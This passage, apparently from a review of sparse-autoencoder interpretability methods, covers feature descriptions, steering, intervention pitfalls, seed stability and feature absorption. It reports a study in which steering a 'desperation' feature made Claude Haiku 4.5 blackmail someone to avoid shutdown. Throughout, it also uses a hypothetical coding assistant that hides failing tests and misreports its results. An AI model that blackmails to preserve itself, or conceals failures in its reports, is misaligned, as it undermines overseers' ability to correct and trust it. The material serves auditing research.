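The combinations did well because the two kinds of evidence often describe different aspects of a feature. One feature fired on passages about financial and business competition, and amplifying it made the model write about war. Either description alone would mislead a reader, but together they suggest a feature that promotes "war" in commercial settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". In a manual comparison of the two descriptions for 100 features, 41 pairs were similar, 23 combined into a fuller meaning, and in another 23 the output description was a more general version of the input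 one. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation.

Part of the improvement may come from the format of the descriptions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer description gives the sentence writer more chances to include a token that activates the feature. The input evaluation is also lenient, since any positive difference counts as a pass. A combined description is a better guide to what a feature might do, but passing both evaluations provides little information about the feature's error rates or its part in a particular answer.

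The output methods also activated features that had seemed dead. The team used output descriptions to write prompts for 1,850 Gemma-2 features that a public database listed as never firing. These prompts activated 62 per cent of the features in the residual stream and 9 per cent of those in the feed-forward layers. Most of the activated features responded to a single token placed after the marker that opens a text, so they may rarely fire in normal use. But an auditor can't assume that nothing activates a feature just because it never fires in a large collection of text.

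### Choosing features to steer

Steering fails with many features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) attribute this partly to choosing features by the texts that activate them. They give each feature an input score and an output score, both based on the 20 tokens that the feature promotes most in the VocabProj calculation.

The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear among those 20. To find the output score, the researchers steer the feature strongly on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") and look at whichever of the 20 tokens ranks highest among the model's predictions. If that token has rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens and probability p, they compute

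P = (1 − r/V) p

The output score is P with steering minus P without it.

Few of the sampled features from Gemma-2 had both a high input score and a high output score. An early-layer feature for "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Steering it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A later feature for "hair" had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. In general, input scores were high in early layers and output scores were high in late layers, while features in the middle layers scored low on both.

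When Arad and colleagues discarded features with low output scores, the average number of target tokens in a steered text rose from 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. This test is somewhat circular, because the same 20 tokens define both the output score and success. The team therefore also used AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges whether steered text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows instructions.

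The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's published results for sparse autoencoders. Filtering accounts for only part of this gain, since the paper's unfiltered features already scored higher than the published ones. In the paper's own runs, filtering raised the score from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. Putting the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 in AxBench. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), a later paper, supports the narrower conclusion that feature selection matters. It reports that choosing features by activation statistics alone is suboptimal across several steering methods and tasks.

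An auditor should not discard a feature just because its output score is low. The score detects features that directly promote their own tokens. A feature for a plan or an intention would more likely act through other features in later layers.

### Two "green" features and their downstream connections

Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) examined those later features in *Circuits Updates*. They work on Anthropic's interpretability team, which asks readers to treat the post like preliminary experiments a colleague might share at a lab meeting. Their features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and learns to reproduce what the model's feed-forward layers compute.

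Their first example is the prompt "What is the color of grass?", with an instruction to answer in one word. Two features in similar middle layers, A and B, fire on the same token of the prompt. Both also fire strongly on code that mentions green, and both directly promote "green" tokens, so the usual evidence gives no reason to expect different effects. Inhibiting Feature B changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting Feature A did not change the answer.

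Goel and colleagues distinguish such features by listing the later features that each one influences. They start with the virtual weight between two features, which is large when the direction the earlier feature adds matches the later feature's input weights. But two features can have a large virtual weight and almost never be active together, so they weight each connection by statistics on how the two features activate together in ordinary text. They call the result TWERA.

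Feature A's strongest connections led to features for hexadecimal colour codes, including one that predicts the next digits of a code. Feature B's led to features for colour names in several languages and in code, including one that makes the model say "green". This suggested that Feature A should matter when the model is asked for the hex value of green. When the researchers inhibited Feature A on that prompt, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). An ablation that changes nothing on one prompt is therefore weak evidence about the feature's effect on other prompts.

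Goel and colleagues then assembled ten groups of three to five look-alike features. In each group, inhibiting exactly one of the features changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates from most to least likely to be that feature, and scored each ranking as

(rank of the correct feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0 and random guessing averages 0.5.

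| Information given about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Top activating texts | 0.457 |
| Top activating texts and directly promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Top activating texts and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the activating texts alone, Opus did only slightly better than chance. In a group of four, the full information would improve the correct feature's average rank from about 2.4 to about 2.1. Ten groups are too few to estimate the gain precisely. Every group also contained one effective feature, so the test can't measure how often downstream connections would suggest that a feature matters when none of the candidates does.

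The second example is closer to an audit. The researchers tested several features related to desperation on Claude Haiku 4.5 in a blackmail scenario, where an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Haiku usually identifies the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Only one of the features had downstream connections that suggested acting out of desperation, while the others connected to features about discussing it. Strengthening that feature made the model commit blackmail, but strengthening any of the others did not.

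The connections identified the right feature, but the experiment shows only that steering with it is sufficient to produce blackmail in this scenario. The unsteered model refused, so the experiment can't show whether the feature causes blackmail without steering. To show that desperation causes blackmail, researchers would need to find runs in which the unsteered model resorts to blackmail, then stop it by inhibiting the feature. The same limit applies when developers steer models they are about to release.

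### Features that steer but never fire

Both "green" features were active on the prompt, but a feature can also have a strong effect when steered even though it never fires for the concept in question. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows this in a toy model whose true features are known. The model compresses 32 features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained a good autoencoder and a deliberately poor one on the model, matched each of the 22 to the learned feature with the closest decoder direction, and presented each true feature alone 500 times.

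In the poor autoencoder, 17 of the 22 matched features (77 per cent) never fired, so ablating them had no effect. In the good one, 2 of the 22 (9 per cent) never fired. Bal's abstract describes the 77 per cent as a share of features that pass the standard bar for a match, a cosine of 0.90, but only one of the 17 passed it. In a rerun with stricter numerical settings, 3 of the 18 matches above the bar (17 per cent) were inert in the poor autoencoder, and again 2 of 22 were inert in the good one.

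The two failures in the good autoencoder have a geometric cause. A model with too few dimensions can store two features as opposites on one axis, such as "tree" at (3, 0) and "fog" at (−3, 0). An autoencoder can cover that axis with a single feature whose direction is (1, 0). Because the encoder turns negative values into zero, the feature fires for trees but never for fog. Bal would call it read-inert for fog, since monitoring it will not detect fog and ablating it when fog is present changes nothing. It is not write-inert, however, because subtracting its direction from the activations will produce fog.

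Bal found five such pairs across the two autoencoders in the rerun. In each pair, ablation had no effect on the feature at the negative end, while steering moved that feature's output 143 to 310 times as much as it moved the average of the others.

This is a small study by one author, and its percentages are not reliable estimates for language models. Bal also tested a published autoencoder for GPT-2 with 83 concepts. Only seven had a matching feature, even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, and one of those seven never fired. The example with opposite features is still a reason not to treat successful steering as evidence that a feature will work as an alarm. Checking whether the feature fires on known cases takes very little computation.

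### When an intervention misleads

An intervention puts the model into a state that its input did not produce, and that perhaps no input could produce. One experiment in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) adds a direction of length 1,000 to the activations of a Qwen model, which have an average length of about 840 while the model is writing.

Much smaller changes can also push activations outside their normal range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the normal activations for some concept fill a circle of radius r around the origin. Copying the first coordinate of the activation (r, 0) into the activation (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the circle although each coordinate is normal. They found departures from the normal range with several common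 methods, even when an autoencoder only reconstructed the activations. Many departures are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute. Others, which they call "pernicious", activate a pathway that natural inputs never use, and the model gives the expected answer for the wrong reason.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, constructed a tiny network in which this happens. Their argument concerns activation patching, in which researchers copy part of the model's internal state from a run on one input into a run on another. To patch along a single direction v of length 1, they replace h with

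h + (v · h_source − v · h) v

The network turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals x. Patching along (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the effect we would expect if the direction stored x. But the difference between the inputs came from the first value, which has no influence on the output, and the patch changed the output through the second value, which is always zero when the network runs normally. The network itself uses the third value to produce the output, and the patch left that value unchanged.

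Makelov and colleagues report a similar pattern in GPT-2. They used unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go shopping, John hands a drink to somebody, and the model should supply the name "Mary". Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction so that patching it changes the model's answer. They used it to find a direction in one feed-forward layer, and patching that direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 per cent. Patching the entire layer, which contains that direction, slightly increased the preference. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights cancel, the reduction shrank to 13.5 per cent.

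Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They applied the same test to the third hidden value of the toy network, which carries the signal. After they removed the part of that direction that the output weights cancel, the patch raised the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5. By that test, the genuine direction would also count as an illusion. They also note that the patch in GPT-2 changed the predicted name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share the task, so one of them can matter without changing the answer by itself.

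Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't define an illusion, but their reply doesn't explain how part of a layer can do what the whole layer cannot. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) give a general explanation in *Whose Effect Is It?*, where they prove that the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole, as long as the output responds roughly in proportion to a change. If patching the whole state moves the output by 2 and patching one part moves it by 6, patching the rest must move it by −4.

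DAS usually trains on an objective that rewards larger effects, so it tends to select part of the model's state and leave out the rest, which would counteract it. In one film-review task with a small Qwen model, a trained direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, so that training aimed for the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared. A larger effect is therefore not stronger evidence that a direction carries the concept. An auditor can judge the size of the effect by comparing it with the effect of patching the whole state, which involves no training.

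It is uncertain how often unused pathways mislead researchers in practice. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they did not alter the models' normal answers, and the researchers could switch them off to see which interventions depended on them. On a pronoun task, they trained DAS directions in models with three kinds of planted pathway that push individual neurons outside their normal range. Between 81 and 100 per cent of the successful patches worked mainly through the planted pathways. Measuring how far an intervention had moved the activations from their normal values did not expose the problem, because on this task, by two common measures, the misleading successes were closer to normal than the genuine ones.

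In the unmodified models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. When Liu and Chen tried the same check on planted pathways, it caught 80 to 94 per cent of the misleading successes that pushed single neurons out of range, but at most 2.6 per cent of those in which every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. The low rate in the unmodified models is therefore reassuring only about the first kind of pathway.

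A dictionary feature is less exposed to this problem than a DAS direction, because nobody trained it to change a particular answer. But an auditor who steers ten thousand features and reports the one with the largest effect has also selected for effect, and needs to test that feature again on new prompts.

### Controls for a causal claim

Random directions show how much of a feature's effect could come from any disturbance to the model. *Steering grids* compares features with random directions added at the same strengths, using 50 of them at its main setting. A feature with no special effect would outdo all 50 by chance about once in 51 tries, compared with once in six if there were only five random directions.

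Most random directions have little to do with any concept, so a feature can easily have a larger effect than they do. Look-alike features are a stricter control. If Goel and colleagues had compared Feature B only with random directions, they would have learned that something related to green mattered, but they would have missed that Feature A didn't. If several look-alikes change the answer, the evidence supports a claim about the group, not about any single feature in it.

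Researchers also need to steer at a range of strengths and plot the effect at each one as a dose curve. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that, in a nine-billion-parameter model, 2.7 per cent of the tested features in one layer failed to respond even at the highest strength, compared with 46 per cent in a deeper layer. Testing only one moderate strength could therefore make many features look inert. The curve also shows whether an effect begins within the feature's natural range, and whether the text is still coherent when it does. If "primary" is steered so strongly that the model can write only "school", the result is not evidence of a subtle effect. Researchers should also vary the prompts, because Hoang and colleagues cite earlier findings that the same steering can have different effects on different inputs, sometimes the opposite of the intended one.

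The most relevant evidence for an explanation is ablation on natural inputs where the behaviour occurs. The auditor of the coding assistant would collect tasks on which the assistant has misreported its tests and run them repeatedly with and without the "concealment" feature. Suppose the assistant misreports in 80 of 200 ordinary runs and in 30 of 200 after the ablation, but the count stays near 80 when the auditor ablates look-alikes or makes random changes of the same size. The feature then contributes to false reports on tasks of this kind, although the 30 remaining cases must have some other cause.

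If the count had stayed at 80 after the first ablation, the auditor could not yet have ruled the feature out, because near-duplicates might carry the same information. The next step would be to ablate the feature and its near-duplicates together, at every token. If the count falls, the auditor also needs to read what the assistant writes in the runs where it no longer misreports. If it now admits that it deleted the failing test, the ablation has changed the behaviour in question, but if it has stopped mentioning tests, the ablation may only have damaged its ability to write a report.

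## Why do repeated training runs find different features?

Suppose the auditor trains a second sparse autoencoder on the same layer of the coding assistant, with the same text and settings, and changes only the random seed, which determines the weights that training starts from. The second dictionary may contain no "concealment" feature. The auditor then has to ask whether the first one reflected the assistant or an accident of one training run. (Neurons don't raise this question, because finding them takes no second network.)

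### Matching two dictionaries

The features in a dictionary have no meaningful order, so researchers match them between two dictionaries by direction, usually the decoder direction. The simplest rule, nearest match, pairs each feature with the one in the other dictionary with the highest cosine similarity. Several features can then have the same partner. The Hungarian algorithm prevents this by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. If the first dictionary has two nearly identical "tree" features and the second has only one, nearest match pairs both with it, while one-to-one matching leaves one with a poor partner.

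One-to-one matching is also much slower. EleutherAI needed eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory to match dictionaries of 131,000 features. The choice of rule seems to make little difference to the matches, since Gerasimov and colleagues found almost the same set of matched features in GPT-2 with either one.

Most studies count two features as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. Chance matches are very unlikely at this threshold. In GPT-2's 768-dimensional residual stream, the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given feature would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.14. But matched features can still be far from identical, since their directions can be up to about 46 degrees apart.

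Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a stricter rule. They matched features one to one by encoder weights and again by decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with both cosines at least 0.7. They trained two dictionaries of about 32,000 features on one feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. The two shared 42 per cent of their features. For dictionaries of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the share was about 30 per cent. Adding runs raised the share of features with a match only slowly. When they trained nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight.

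Features that recurred in more runs had higher detection scores on average, but many unshared features also scored well. One, with a detection score of 0.87, fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature matched to it in the other dictionary, with a similarity of only 0.10, fired on word fragments. Anyone who had trained only the second dictionary would have missed this easily interpreted feature.

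### Which features recur

A single comparison can't distinguish a feature that nearly always recurs from one that happened to recur once. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 and calculated, for each feature, the share of the other 95 autoencoders that contained a match. This share averaged about 75 per cent. Roughly half of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and 8 to 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent.

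To measure how much each group matters, the researchers replaced GPT-2's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, left some features out, and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Unstable features fire on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one, which more than made up for the difference (4 × 0.18 = 0.72). Removing large numbers of unstable features still made predictions only modestly worse, while removing far fewer stable ones worsened them much more.

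Many unstable features respond to spelling, such as "wr" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often respond to phrases such as "no longer" or to grammatical roles. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the descriptions of unstable features and 11 per cent of the descriptions of stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88 per cent accuracy from the descriptions alone.

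When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although many features still had high detection scores. Stability therefore distinguished the trained model from the random one, which automated interpretability scores failed to do in the experiments of Heap and colleagues.

The researchers took the main directions along which one run's unstable features lie and found that these directions accounted for other runs' unstable features nearly as well as for that run's own. They infer that the runs often find the same subspace (the set of points reachable by combining a group of directions) but divide it into different features.

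The overlap is weaker evidence than it seems because the subspace is large. Its effective dimension is about 60 to 65 per cent of the full 768 dimensions, and even a random direction would have around 60 per cent of its squared length inside a subspace of that size. But a classifier trained on the decoder directions of one run could also identify the unstable features of another, so these features do lie in recognisable parts of the space.

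A synthetic test makes the mechanism more plausible. The researchers created 80 features with unrelated directions and 20 in one plane, all within a 32-dimensional space. The autoencoders found the 80 in nearly every run, while the features they learned in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. A crowded subspace is therefore enough to make features unstable, though the researchers don't claim that it explains every unstable feature in GPT-2.

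### Three axes and their rotation

Two runs can find the same subspace and have no feature in common, even in three dimensions. Suppose one run learns the coordinate axes, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3

The directions in the second set also have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The cosine between an axis and a rotated direction is one of the direction's coordinates, so it is either 0.67 or −0.33. No pair reaches 0.7, so a study using that threshold would report that the runs share no features, even though both sets span the whole space.

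Sparsity may or may not favour one of them, depending on the activations that the model produces. The table gives the strength of each feature for three possible activations, with negative strengths set to zero as in a standard encoder:

| Activations | Strengths with the axes | Strengths with the rotated set |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 4) | 3, 2, 4 (total 9) | 2, 4, 3 (total 9) |
| (3, 0, 0) | 3, 0, 0 (total 3) | 2, 2, 0 (total 4, squared error 1) |
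| (2, 2, −1) | 2, 2, 0 (total 4, squared error 1) | 3, 0, 0 (total 3) |

In the first row, both dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly, with three active features and the same total strength. If all of the model's activations were like this, both would have the same loss and the random seed would decide between them. In the second row, only one concept is present, and the axes represent it with one feature, while the rotated set uses two and still leaves an error. So training will favour the axes if their concepts often occur alone. If the model's activations tend to lie along the rotated directions, as in the third row, training will favour the rotated set.

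*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) gives general conditions under which separate runs should agree. The reconstruction must be accurate, and the training data must cover the activations densely. Concepts that occur together must have sufficiently different directions, and they must occur in varied combinations, so that no two always appear together. Activations like those in the first row would violate this last condition.

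They also prove that two autoencoders with identical dictionaries can activate different features on the same input. For example, the toy dictionary allows two good descriptions of a tree beside a sidewalk, and two encoders could produce different ones. So even if a second run finds a matching direction, the feature may not fire on the same texts.

### Limited space and limited data

Besides rotation, the size of the dictionary can make runs disagree. A dictionary may be too small to hold all of the model's features, so that each run learns a different selection. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, simulated this with 800 true features, some much more common than others, and dictionaries of 80. The common features took up a disproportionate share of the dictionary, and the autoencoders recovered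 the rare ones poorly. A dictionary that is too large can also cause disagreement. With 160 entries for 80 true features, each run recovered the true features well, at an average similarity of 0.95, but the similarity between runs was only 0.77. Several learned features matched the same true feature about equally well, and different runs learned different ones.

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that recovery of the true features can fail abruptly. When they raised the number of true features in their synthetic data from about 3,000 to about 12,000, a TopK dictionary's average similarity to those features fell from 0.98 to 0.18. Recovery also got worse as some features became much rarer than others. Across their settings, dictionaries that agreed more between runs were usually closer to the true features (correlation 0.90).

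Choi and colleagues think that part of the problem lies in the encoder, which has to estimate every feature's strength in a single step. They replaced it with a separate optimisation for each input. Their method recovered the synthetic features almost perfectly and, on activations from real vision and language models, produced dictionaries 17.6 per cent more consistent than the average of six standard designs. The synthetic result warrants some caution because the researchers built the data as sparse sums of random directions, which is the structure the method looks for.

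Runs also find different features when they are trained on too little data, even if their reconstructions are good. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. By Paulo and Belrose's rule, an autoencoder trained on five million tokens shared 2 per cent of its features with the reference, and one trained on 50 million shared 29 per cent. Reconstruction came close to the reference with far less data than feature matching required. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which reconstruction seemed to have converged while the similarity between runs was within 1.5 per cent of what random dictionaries would produce.

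More training reduces the disagreement but does not remove it. In GPT-2, the share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8 per cent by ten billion tokens.

### Predicting stability from one run

Repeated training takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues tried to predict from a single dictionary which features would recur (*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). Their classifier uses six statistics, including how often a feature fires, how strongly it fires, and how close its ten nearest neighbours are. On Pythia-70M, it ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for firing frequency alone. It worked nearly as well on larger Pythia models, but on GPT-2 it did worse than chance until the researchers rescaled the statistics to fit the new model.

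Crowding was the best single predictor of whether a feature recurred across runs, and features with close neighbours recurred more often than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave more room for rotation. They checked whether crowded features were simply matching any nearby direction. Stable features fired on the same tokens as their matches, with a median correlation of 0.90, but had almost no correlation with their second-best matches.

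Lim and colleagues see this as evidence against the idea that runs divide up a shared subspace differently. But they tested only features that recur across runs, and Gerasimov and colleagues proposed the idea to explain features that don't. Both findings can therefore be right. The classifier is also of limited use for rare features, because the researchers excluded any that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.3 million tokens.

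### Consistency as a goal

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should report agreement between runs as routinely as they report reconstruction and sparsity. People share dictionaries and reuse the labels attached to them, and they can't reproduce a finding that depends on the seed. The metric that Song and colleagues propose, called PW-MCC, is the average similarity under the best one-to-one matching:

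PW-MCC(A, A′) = max_π (1/n) Σ_i |cos(a_i, a′_π(i))|

Here a_i is one of the n decoder directions in dictionary A, and π assigns each of them a partner in A′. For the axes and the rotated set, every pair in the best matching has a cosine of 0.67, so the score is 0.67. The vertical bars remove the sign, so two opposite directions count as a perfect match. That is questionable for a standard autoencoder, which can't use negative strengths and needs a separate feature for each direction.

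Some changes to training make dictionaries more consistent and may also make them more useful. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) describes adding a small penalty on large weights when training dictionaries on Pythia-70M. More features recurred across three runs, and steering succeeded about twice as often, but average interpretability scores hardly changed. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, removed duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary.

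Song and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent dictionary can still misrepresent the model. All the runs minimise the same loss, so any distortion that lowers the loss is likely to recur. For example, another seed would probably produce the toy dictionary's "tree by a sidewalk" feature again, even if the model had no such concept.

### Why the percentages differ

Song and colleagues report a PW-MCC of about 0.80 on Pythia-160M and conclude that high consistency is achievable. Paulo and Belrose found that only 42 per cent of features were shared on the same model and concluded that there is no universal set to find. These numbers are less contradictory than they seem, because studies count different things:

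| Study | Model and dictionary size | What the number measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 | Features with the same encoder and decoder partner, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 | The same | about 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | Average share of other runs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | about 75% |
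| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192 | Features with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in both of two other runs | 64% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 | Average decoder cosine, with no threshold | 0.80 |

The share of matched features can vary widely for the same average similarity of 0.80. If every pair had a cosine of 0.8, all would pass the 0.7 threshold. If half had a cosine of 1 and half had 0.6, the average would be the same but only half would pass. The share is lower if the encoders must match as well, or if a feature must match in every run.

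Overlap between runs also depends on the training settings, falling as dictionaries get larger and rising with longer training. When Lim and colleagues raised K from 64 to 256, the share of stable features fell from 64 per cent to 3 per cent, partly because most features in the K = 256 dictionaries never fired. Most of these studies feed the data to every run in the same order, which probably makes the dictionaries easier to match. Even similar experiments can give different results. An earlier EleutherAI post on 32,768-feature dictionaries for the same Pythia layer reported 53 per cent overlap, while the later paper reported 42 per cent.

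It is harder to explain why studies disagree on whether standard or TopK autoencoders are more stable. Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues, found that standard autoencoders, which use a sparsity penalty, are more stable. In GPT-2, only 0.3 per cent of the standard autoencoders' features were unstable, though their reconstructions were worse. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had earlier described its training as robust to a change of seed. Song and colleagues, however, found TopK more consistent, and their standard autoencoders had many rare features that matched poorly across runs. They tuned each type to maximise PW-MCC, which may account for some of the difference, but nobody has tested this directly.

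### A recurring feature or a recurring conclusion?

An auditor who keeps only the features that recur in nearly every run could discard rare features that matter. Judging by the masking experiment, most of the discarded features would have little effect on the model, but that experiment measured the average effect on ordinary text. If a feature fires on one token in a million and removing it raises the loss on that token by 5, the average loss rises by only 0.000005, even though the feature may determine what the model does at that point.

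Rare features are the least likely to recur across training runs. In Song and colleagues' Pythia dictionaries, the average similarity between matched features was 0.96 for the most frequent group and 0.51 for the rarest, which fired at most about twice per million tokens. A feature for hiding failed tests could easily be that rare.

An auditor looking for leads should therefore use extra runs to collect more features, not to filter out those that fail to recur. Suppose each run has a 30 per cent chance of learning a useful "concealment" feature. Five independent runs would find it at least once 83 per cent of the time, but a filter requiring it in all five would keep it only 0.2 per cent of the time. A feature used as an alarm doesn't need to recur either, because the auditor can measure its error rates and keep using the same dictionary.

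An explanation should not depend on the seed, and a matching direction in another dictionary is not enough to show that it doesn't. Li (2026) found this in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, which studied two vision encoders, models that turn images into activations. Li ablated a feature, separately ablated its match from another run, and compared the changes in the vision encoder's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change from ablating the original feature. Depending on the vision encoder, layer and dictionary size, 12, 41 or 70 per cent of pairs passed, and none did when Li shuffled the partners. In the 12 per cent setting, 208 of the 512 pairs whose autoencoder encoder and decoder cosines were both above 0.7 failed.

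The 0.7 threshold is too loose for this purpose. At the layer where the ablation takes place, the squared difference between what the two features add, relative to the first, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between their decoder directions, ρ measures how closely their strengths agree across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even if the features always fire together at the same strength, so that ρ and r are 1, a cosine of 0.7 gives 0.6. The limit in Li's test, applied at this layer, is 0.25. This simpler comparison predicted the result at the encoder's output for nearly all pairs, so an auditor could use it to screen matches before running the full test.

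Even when two runs find the same subspace, removing a feature from one set can have an effect that no removal from the other can reproduce. In the example with three axes, removing the first axis from (3, 2, 4) leaves (0, 2, 4), but removing features from the rotated set cannot give that result, whichever ones are chosen. Li also tried replacing the matched feature with a fitted combination of features from the second dictionary, but this fixed at most 11 of the poorly matched pairs in any setting.

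But the auditor's conclusion may hold even if no single feature recurs. In the earlier example, ablating the "concealment" feature reduced false test reports from 80 to 30 in 200 runs. The auditor would repeat the analysis with a second dictionary, choosing features by the same rule, ablating them and comparing them with the same controls. Suppose the new dictionary has no general "concealment" feature but has "hiding a mistake" and "misleading a supervisor", and ablating both reduces the false reports to 35. The auditor would then reach the same conclusion, that concealment contributes to the false reports.

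The second dictionary might instead have a feature with a cosine of 0.75 to the original, so that the feature recurs by the usual standard, but ablating it might leave the count at 78. Or the count might fall when the auditor ablates features for "test results" and "reports of success". That drop would confirm that the false reports depend on something in this layer, but it would not support concealment as the explanation.

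A large dictionary has so many combinations of features that an auditor could probably find one that reproduces almost any result. Before looking at the second dictionary, the auditor should therefore write down the conclusion, the rule for choosing features and the maximum number to ablate. The auditor should then test the chosen features on tasks that weren't used to choose them.

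## Do features survive a change in dictionary size?

The auditor also has to choose how many features the dictionary has, and nothing about the coding assistant determines that number. A dictionary of 16,000 features might contain one for "concealment". A dictionary of 130,000 features for the same layer might contain "hiding a mistake", "keeping a surprise" and "withholding a diagnosis", with or without a general concealment feature.

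### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, several narrower features replace one broad feature when the dictionary gets larger. Bricken and colleagues, for example, found a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger dictionary it became three features: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text.

Splitting does little harm if the narrow features together cover the broad one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes such a case in a published dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, which has one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Anyone who finds both can tell whether a token starts with the letter.

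Their paper is mainly about a worse outcome, which they call feature absorption. A general feature stops firing on some of its cases because a more specific feature fires on them instead. The general feature still looks general because its strongest examples don't show the cases it misses.

To see why training produces this, suppose a model represents "starts with L" and "lion" by perpendicular unit vectors a and b, respectively. Its activations are a on the token "lamp" and a + b on "lion". The natural dictionary has one feature for each concept, and both fire on "lion".

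In this dictionary, absorption changes the decoder direction of the "lion" feature to a + b, so the feature supplies the letter as well as the animal. It also changes the encoder weights of the "starts with L" feature to a − b, so on "lion" that feature gets (a − b) · (a + b) = 1 − 1 = 0 and does not fire.

| Token | Activations | Strengths without absorption | Strengths with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
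| "lamp" | a | "starts with L" 1, "lion" 0 | "starts with L" 1, "lion" 0 |
| "lion" | a + b | "starts with L" 1, "lion" 1 | "starts with L" 0, "lion" 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both tokens perfectly, so only the sparsity penalty distinguishes them. If 50 tokens in a thousand start with L and five of those are "lion", the strengths add up to 45 + 5 × 2 = 55 without absorption and to 50 with it. Chanin and colleagues prove the general version. If δ is the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1, the expected penalty is proportional to

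p_lion (2 − δ) + p_other

where p_lion is the share of tokens that are "lion" and p_other the share of other tokens that start with L. The penalty falls steadily as δ rises, so training pushes towards full absorption.

The proof allows the direction a + b to be longer than 1. Many autoencoders fix the length of every decoder direction at 1, so "lion" has to fire at a strength of 1.41. The total is then about 52, still less than 55. A TopK autoencoder has no penalty, but it also benefits because firing one feature instead of two leaves room for another.

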